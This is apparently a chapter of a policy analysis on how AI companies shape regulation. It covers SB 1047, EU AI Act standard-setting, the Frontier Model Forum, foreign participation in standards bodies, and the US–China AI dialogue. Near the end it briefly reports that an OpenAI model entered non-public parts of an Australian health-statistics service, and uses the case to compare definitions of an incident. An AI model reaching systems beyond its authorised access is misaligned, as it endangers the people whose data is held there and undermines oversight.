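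Frequent changes in which company leads could still make capture a little harder, because a company that may be second next year has reason to be wary of a rule that favours whoever is first. That doesn't give it a reason to oppose a rule that saves all the leaders money.

### Open and closed developers

Developers disagree most visibly about whether to publish model weights. Some, such as Mistral, publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can run or modify them. Others, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their leading models private. A rule that makes developers responsible for later misuse is a bigger problem for the first group, because they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

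California's SB 1047 divided the industry in 2024, but only partly along this line. Meta, which then published the weights of its Llama models, objected that the bill would discourage open release. But OpenAI and Google also objected, and OpenAI argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes in July. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, then dropped a planned enforcement division and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. In August, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

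This division made the process more open. Companies argued in public letters, and legislators could compare different developers' claims about cost. It probably also made Anthropic more influential, since a developer's support is worth more to a bill's author when most of the industry opposes the bill. The bill became milder in ways Anthropic had requested, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Different companies wanted the amendments and the veto, so anyone who argues that this was regulatory capture has to specify which of the two they mean.

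More than 100 start-ups also signed a letter against SB 1047, although few of them, if any, could have afforded a training run large enough to be covered. Y Combinator, an investor that backs hundreds of start-ups, organised the letter. Small companies would be expected to find this harder to do on their own. In the example, an investor that owned a tenth of each of the 300 companies would gain €6 million from the clause, enough to make paying for the expert worthwhile. Investors can therefore organise a scattered industry that has no large member of its own, but they may speak for small companies whose priorities differ from theirs.

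Even publishers of open weights disagreed about the EU's code of practice, which Mistral signed and Meta refused to sign. Both companies decided after the drafting had ended, so their decisions show that companies could reject the code, but not who had shaped it. The providers' disagreements also did not get civil society groups into the separate workshops that providers had with the chairs.

Smaller and open-source laboratories complained in August 2026 about the unpublished American framework for reviewing frontier models. They feared that a few dominant companies were shaping rules that would entrench closed models with the government's approval, Nolan reports. People disagreed about who would benefit from the apparent exclusion of open-weight models. It would spare their developers, including Chinese ones, a government review, which could help companies trying to catch up. But it might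 lead customers to prefer models that officials had examined. Companies working with open weights did not know whether they were allowed to submit their models for review.

Letting open-weight developers choose whether to submit a model would have addressed both concerns, and someone from a small laboratory might well have suggested it. The industry was divided in August 2026, but most people on one side were not at the meeting.

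### Model makers and the companies that use their models

Competing developers can also agree on rules that burden a company absent from the discussion. Open and closed developers disagree about releasing weights, but both save money if the law puts duties on the companies that deploy their models rather than on developers. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies were pressing for this in early 2024.

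Under the AI Act, a small company that turns a general-purpose model into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the requirements for one. It may need to know how the model was trained or tested, which only the model's maker can tell it. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) notes that such a company might pass its obligations on to the maker, but a start-up with one supplier has little bargaining power to get that into a contract.

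A standard could help by listing what a maker must hand over. Deployers as a group would gain a great deal from such a list, but there are thousands of them, and each would gain only a little. The makers are few, and each would save a noticeable sum by keeping the list short. This is close to the situation Olson described, although some deployers, such as banks and car manufacturers, are large enough to send their own experts.

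Makers and deployers of AI sometimes want the same thing. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. Officials might mistake agreement among such different companies for a broad consensus, even though job applicants rejected by biased systems also had an interest in when those duties took effect and were not asked to sign.

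### Small companies in European standard-setting

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations that develop or use AI, with between five and 4,000 staff, in fields such as health, finance, manufacturing, law and defence. Only a small fraction actively participated in JTC 21, its working groups or the national mirror committees. Most of the small and medium-sized providers said they were rarely or irregularly involved, mainly because they lacked money, staff and knowledge of how the process worked. Several thought the process favoured large corporations.

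The sample is small, and the study does not show how typical it is. The study also has potential conflicts of interest. Kilian runs CertifAI, which sells AI testing, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also works for CertifAI. Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Mistral and Helsing, two of the companies interviewed. These limits do not cast doubt on the finding about participation, which agrees with what critics of the industry have reported about JTC 21. The cost figures call for more caution because they are companies' own estimates of a burden they would like to reduce.

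The interviewees expected complying with the Act to be expensive. Some put the cost of dedicated staff at about €100,000 a year, plus 10 to 20 per cent of the founder's or managers' time. Legal technology companies estimated €200,000 to €300,000 a year, and a medical technology company thought certification would cost more than €200,000. These estimates cover following the standards, and a seat on the committee would cost extra.

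Even costs of this size may not justify taking part. If clearer drafting would cut a company's €200,000 bill by a quarter, the €50,000 saved would cover a tenth of the cost of the expert in the earlier example. Ten such companies could hire an expert together, and some interviewees suggested forming consortia to do this, but each company would still be tempted to wait for the other nine to pay.

Public money can change this calculation. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme, offered €2.925 million over two years to European standards specialists. At €0.5 million per expert per year, that would fund about three full-time experts, and the programme covers many technologies besides AI. Kilian and colleagues want much larger subsidies that exclude big companies. They also propose a free online portal where any company could read and comment on current drafts. The portal would probably do more for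 openness than the subsidies, because trade unions and academics could read the drafts too.

Small companies now rely mostly on trade associations to speak for them. This may bring them back under the influence of large companies, because some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that big corporations have more control over what associations decide. A committee that hears from a large company and its trade association may therefore treat one opinion as two independent ones.

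Giving small companies more seats would make standard-setting fairer to them, but not necessarily better for the public. The companies in the study wanted later deadlines, and the study recommended fewer and simpler standards. These requests may be sensible, but a large company could have made them too. Small companies also disagree with one another. Medical companies that already followed strict product rules were more confident about the deadlines, while some financial start-ups feared that detailed requirements would favour established institutions. A committee needs to hear about both problems and to include people who represent patients and borrowers.

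### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is open to companies that develop frontier models. The Forum publishes papers on topics such as measuring training compute and testing for dangerous capabilities. The Forum and several philanthropic partners also set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

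Critics can reasonably say that such a body rebuilds a small network inside a growing industry. Even when many companies train models, officials who want a technical answer can go to one organisation with a handful of members. Olson's account of the American Medical Association suggests how this might happen without anyone planning it. Developers join to get warnings and research that outsiders don't receive. Once the Forum has staff and regular meetings, it can write advice for regulators at little extra cost. A start-up that wanted to propose a different way to count compute would have to pay for all the work itself.

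There is less evidence that regulators have adopted the Forum's work. CCIA wanted BIS to use the Forum's principles for counting compute, but there is no final rule to show whether BIS would have agreed. In Europe, officials can compare the Forum's method with the one from Erben and colleagues and ask why the two differ, which helps guard against relying on the industry.

The members also act separately when their interests differ. Five of the six signed the EU's code, and only four signed the White House Accord. They had also taken different sides on SB 1047. The Forum helps its members agree on technical methods, but it evidently can't make them agree on policy.

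Its defenders can use Olson's argument too, because companies are also tempted to let others pay for safety research. Suppose a test for dangerous biological knowledge costs €3 million to develop and would be worth €1 million to each of six developers. No company would pay for it alone, even though the six together would gain twice what it cost. A joint body can split the cost among them. It can also pass on a warning quickly when one member discovers a way around its safety filters that would work on other companies' models. If the company published the warning, attackers would see it too.

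That is a good argument for keeping some of the Forum's exchanges private and limiting who receives them. It does not apply to advice on which training runs a law should count, since attackers gain nothing from reading that. Closing the Forum would not help, because the same companies would still be the largest and would advise officials one at a time, in meetings that leave less of a record than a published paper. A regulator could instead accept the Forum's technical advice only if the Forum published it with any members' objections, and smaller developers and independent engineers had time to reply.

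## What changes when competitors are foreign

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. They are domestic companies to officials in Washington, but to officials in Brussels they are foreign companies that supply much of the AI Europeans use. Officials in both places must also consider Chinese developers. Foreign competitors may join the committee that writes a rule, or officials may exclude them. They may also work through a rival standards body. Even without taking part, they can affect a rule when domestic companies argue that strict rules would let foreign rivals overtake them.

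### Foreign companies on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) lists four Huawei representatives among the 143 JTC 21 members the group identified, and none from any other Chinese company. Microsoft and IBM also had four each. American companies supplied almost a quarter of the corporate representatives.

These companies need no special permission to take part, because a multinational can join the standards body of any country where it has an office. Microsoft employees have regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations.

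An American company's European staff can even help write an international standard that Europe then adopts. According to JTC 21's August 2024 work list, published in ETUC's newsletter, an IBM employee in Germany was the editor of ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, and a Microsoft employee in Britain was the editor of a companion standard on machine learning. JTC 21 had already adopted both standards.

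Foreign participation opens the network mainly to large companies. Huawei and Microsoft are competitors, so each has a reason to question a clause that suits the other. A small Korean developer without a European office could comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but it would have trouble getting a seat.

### Keeping companies out

The EU may soon exclude some foreign companies from part of this work. Under a proposed revision of its Cybersecurity Act, the Commission could designate "high-risk suppliers" based on security assessments that include non-technical risks. Article 100(4)(a) would bar these suppliers from helping to develop, assess or decide on cybersecurity standards that the Commission has requested, according to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes*. If the Commission designated Huawei, its experts would probably have to leave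 at least JTC 21's work on the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act.

ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, objects that a general ban conflicts with the openness that EU law and world trade principles require. It says its own rules already let it deal with security concerns case by case. It also warns that a company barred in Europe could keep working on the same subjects at ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. This risk is real because Europe adopts many of its standards from ISO and the IEC.

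ETSI has its own interests in the proposal. It is funded partly by fees from its members, more than 900 organisations from 64 countries. It also opposes a provision that would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, draft technical specifications, which is now the job of bodies like ETSI.

The ban would be hard to enforce without better disclosure, because even the Commission has no list of the experts' employers. A Huawei engineer who registered under the company's name would have to leave, but a consultant paid by Huawei could stay unless he had to name his clients.

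One such restriction has already backfired on the United States. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The listing stopped American companies from sharing non-public information with Huawei, and many took this as a ban on joining standards work alongside it (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). An engineer who explained an unpublished design at a meeting might have broken export law if someone from Huawei was listening. The safest course for American companies was to stay away from meetings that Huawei could still attend.

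BIS relaxed the restriction in June 2020 so that companies could share some technology with Huawei for standards work. Companies still wanted a broader exemption when the Carnegie Endowment reviewed the issue.

Exclusion can also affect companies from friendly countries. In July 2022 the Commission issued guidance that limited an expert group on radio equipment to representatives of companies headquartered and controlled in the EU. ITIF's *How the EU Is Using Technology Standards as a Protectionist Tool* (2022) points out that ETSI's representative at the time was its vice-chair, who worked for Intel's European office. ITIF, an American think tank, opposes such limits.

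Excluding companies by nationality closes the network, but it can be justified. A supplier controlled by a hostile government might push for weak security requirements or learn about unfixed flaws. However, exclusion does little to reduce industry influence overall, because European companies remain and have fewer rivals to contradict them. A committee could instead close only the sessions on unpublished flaws and let everyone comment on the text.

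### How international standards reach Europe

European and international committees often cover the same subjects. According to its work list, the European AI committee, JTC 21, has a policy of using international work wherever possible to save time and avoid conflicting standards. Many of JTC 21's texts therefore come from SC 42, the international AI committee.

| How JTC 21 gets a text | Examples from August 2024 |
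|---|---|
| Adopts a finished ISO/IEC standard | Terminology, guidance on risk management, data life cycle |
| Develops it jointly, with ISO in the lead | System logging, transparency taxonomy, treatment of unwanted bias |
| Writes it in Europe | Quality management, risk management, trustworthiness, managing bias |

JTC 21 declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC. ETUC cites only the "specificities of the European context" as the reason. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 by saying that the standard's notion of risk does not fit the AI Act, and JTC 21 probably declined for the same reason. A joint text on risk management would have needed support from countries without a law like the AI Act, which could reasonably have asked for something more general.

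Writing these two standards in Europe excluded national bodies from other continents, but it may have made the work more open to European trade unions and consumer groups, which have no automatic seat at SC 42. Moving a standard to an international body brings in more countries but can leave out some of the people the standard is meant to protect.

The European Commission says that some international standards may still fit European law, partly because many European experts helped to write them.

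### Chinese proposals and adopted text

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice-president of Futurewei, Huawei's research arm, chaired SC 42. Futurewei is based in the United States, and the American standards institute runs SC 42's secretariat, so the appointment is weaker evidence of Chinese influence than the Huawei link alone suggests. A chair can steer a discussion, but neither the post nor the employer is evidence of what ended up in a standard.

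Research on Chinese influence has dealt more with telecoms than with AI. Clingendael's *Standardisation in practice* describes how China gives state resources to companies that take part, seeks leading posts on committees, hosts meetings and submits complete technical proposals early. These practices follow the formal rules and, apart from the degree of state direction, resemble what large Western companies do in JTC 21.

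Some writers treat Chinese technology companies' proposals to standards bodies as a question of corporate influence as well as national rivalry. Wouters, in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, uses such proposals at the ITU to discuss corporate capture and democratic accountability. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) deals with Western concern about the growing number of Chinese representatives, especially from Huawei, in leading posts at standards bodies.

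Proposals and posts are easier to count than influence. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed New IP, a new basic protocol for the internet, at the ITU. The proposal drew a lot of attention and opposition, but the ITU did not adopt it as a standard. New IP would therefore appear in a count of proposals but not in a count of adopted text.

The European Chamber of Commerce in China put the country's share of international technical standards at 1.8 per cent in 2021, according to *European business says technical standards new battleground for China, rest of world*. The Chamber also said the share was growing quickly and that Huawei led many contributions on 5G. The figure covers all kinds of products, so it can't show how much of an AI standard came from China.

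Voo and Creemers (2021), in *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies*, warn that judging China's actual influence takes a more detailed understanding of the field, because many organisations write digital standards and both companies and governments take part. For AI, a researcher would have to trace proposals into the final texts at SC 42 and the ITU, then check which countries used those texts, since a standard gives its author little power if nobody follows it.

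### The competition argument

Foreign developers can affect a rule even if they never send anyone to a meeting. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Domestic rules slow domestic developers.
2. Foreign rivals do not slow down.
3. Falling behind those rivals would do more harm than the rules prevent.
4. Domestic rules should therefore be light.

People who make the argument often leave out the third premise, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

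Whether the first premise is true depends on the rule. Reporting alone probably doesn't slow any developer noticeably. BIS estimated that it would have taken the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which is the work of about three full-time employees. Developers would not have had to stop training while they waited for BIS to read their answers. A developer may worry that a report will prompt officials to intervene, which could certainly slow it down, but that is an objection to the intervention rather than to reporting.

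Reviewing models before release delays them, but the delay may not accumulate. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead of its closest foreign rival. If every model waits 30 days for review, the developer's lead in released models falls to about six months and stays there, because its engineers can work on the next model during the review. If a rule instead slowed all its research by 10 per cent, the developer would lose 1.2 months of progress every year, and its lead would be gone in under six years. These numbers are illustrative, and a late release also reduces revenue that might have funded research.

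The second premise is only partly true of China. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required security assessments and filings for many generative AI services offered to the public. These rules are largely meant to control content, but complying with them still takes time. American export controls also slow Chinese developers. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that new restrictions also cover chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

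Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, though he has an interest in presenting the controls as a success. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was more cautious, saying in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

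In Europe, foreign competitors often face the same rules as domestic companies because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. An American company offering hiring software in Germany, for example, has the same duties as a German one. The Act could still put a German company at a disadvantage in Brazil if that company had to pay for European compliance and its competitor did not sell in the EU.

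The third premise has to be judged rule by rule. A short lead may be vital for finding and fixing software flaws before an enemy exploits them, but worth little for improving a tool that writes advertisements. Rules can also protect a lead. A developer might save months by avoiding a security requirement, but if it guards its model badly and a foreign government steals the weights, its rival gets the benefit of that time.

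Even if all three premises are true, they support rules that are cheap and quick to comply with, not having no rules at all. A quarterly notice is already a light requirement. If a company cited foreign competition to defeat it, a critic who suspected capture would have reason to ask what else the company wanted to avoid.

The competition argument tends to make the network less open to outsiders. Officials often can't check how far ahead a foreign laboratory is, so they rely on secret intelligence or on domestic developers, who are not neutral. Security agencies, which work out of public view, also gain a larger role, as the NSA did under the order of June 2026. But these agencies employ China specialists who have no stake in an AI company and may be harder to sway with vague warnings about losing the race. President Trump is already receptive to the argument. In Shenzhen in November 2026,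 he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### National security for and against reporting

The same rivalry can justify a reporting duty. Officials who know about a large training run in advance can prepare for what the model might do, for example by warning hospitals and power companies to fix known weaknesses. If developers also report how they protect their model weights, officials could find poor security before a foreign spy does.

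One argument against reporting is that a file listing who holds the weights of each leading model and how they protect them would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service. Reports also cover only American developers, so officials might know a great deal about American models and still misjudge how they compare with Chinese ones. Finally, a developer that expects officials to react badly to a test result may not run the test unless the law requires it.

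The danger of theft is a good reason to limit what the government collects. A developer could report the size and date of a training run, and officials could inspect its security plans at its offices without taking copies. The danger is a weaker reason to require no reporting at all, because the model weights are already a target wherever the developer keeps them.

### Open weights from abroad

A national reporting duty may not reach a foreign developer even when people in that country use its models. BIS's proposed rule covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and people in the United States. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model in China with more than 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and a clinic in Ohio downloads them and runs the model on its own server. The laboratory would not have had to report to BIS, and neither would the clinic, because it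 didn't train the model and its server is far too small to count as a large cluster.

The rules on foreign cloud customers planned under the 2023 order could have revealed a Chinese developer that rented American computers, but not one that trained its models on computers in China.

The EU's law has a smaller gap. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. A foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must also appoint a representative in the EU, even if it publishes the weights. But the Commission could struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

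Open weights let evaluators test a model without asking the developer for access. CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025. Hospitals and companies can use such a test to decide which models to avoid, but unlike a report on a training run, it comes only after the model's release.

Domestic reporting can fairly be criticized for burdening American developers when it doesn't cover some of their foreign rivals, but it can still help officials prepare for foreign models. If American developers reach a dangerous capability first and foreign open models follow a year later, an American company's report gives officials about a year to prepare for a version that anyone can download. This warning becomes less valuable as foreign developers catch up, and it has no value if they take the lead.

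### The US–China dialogue

Agreement between governments could cover some of what national rules miss. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost the same except that the American one uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

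In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that China's public summary did not mention testing. Neither government had by then said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning.

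Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said they had agreed that "minimum guardrails" would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent then said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November (United Daily News, Taiwan, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). They do not appear to have published a shared incident threshold or testing rule since.

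A shared definition of an incident would be another technical detail for a small group to settle. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service, and OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached patient records. The same access to a Chinese service would have required a warning to Beijing under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's.

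The group is very small so far because Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue through the arrangements for trade talks. Triolo suggested that technical staff at existing AI safety institutions could run the channel. They would understand the incidents better than trade negotiators, though many would probably know the developers well.

Triolo also said that each government would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. California already requires some of these reports, but they go to the state, and the federal practices CAISSI issued in October are voluntary. An American warning to Beijing could therefore depend on whether a company chose to tell Washington.
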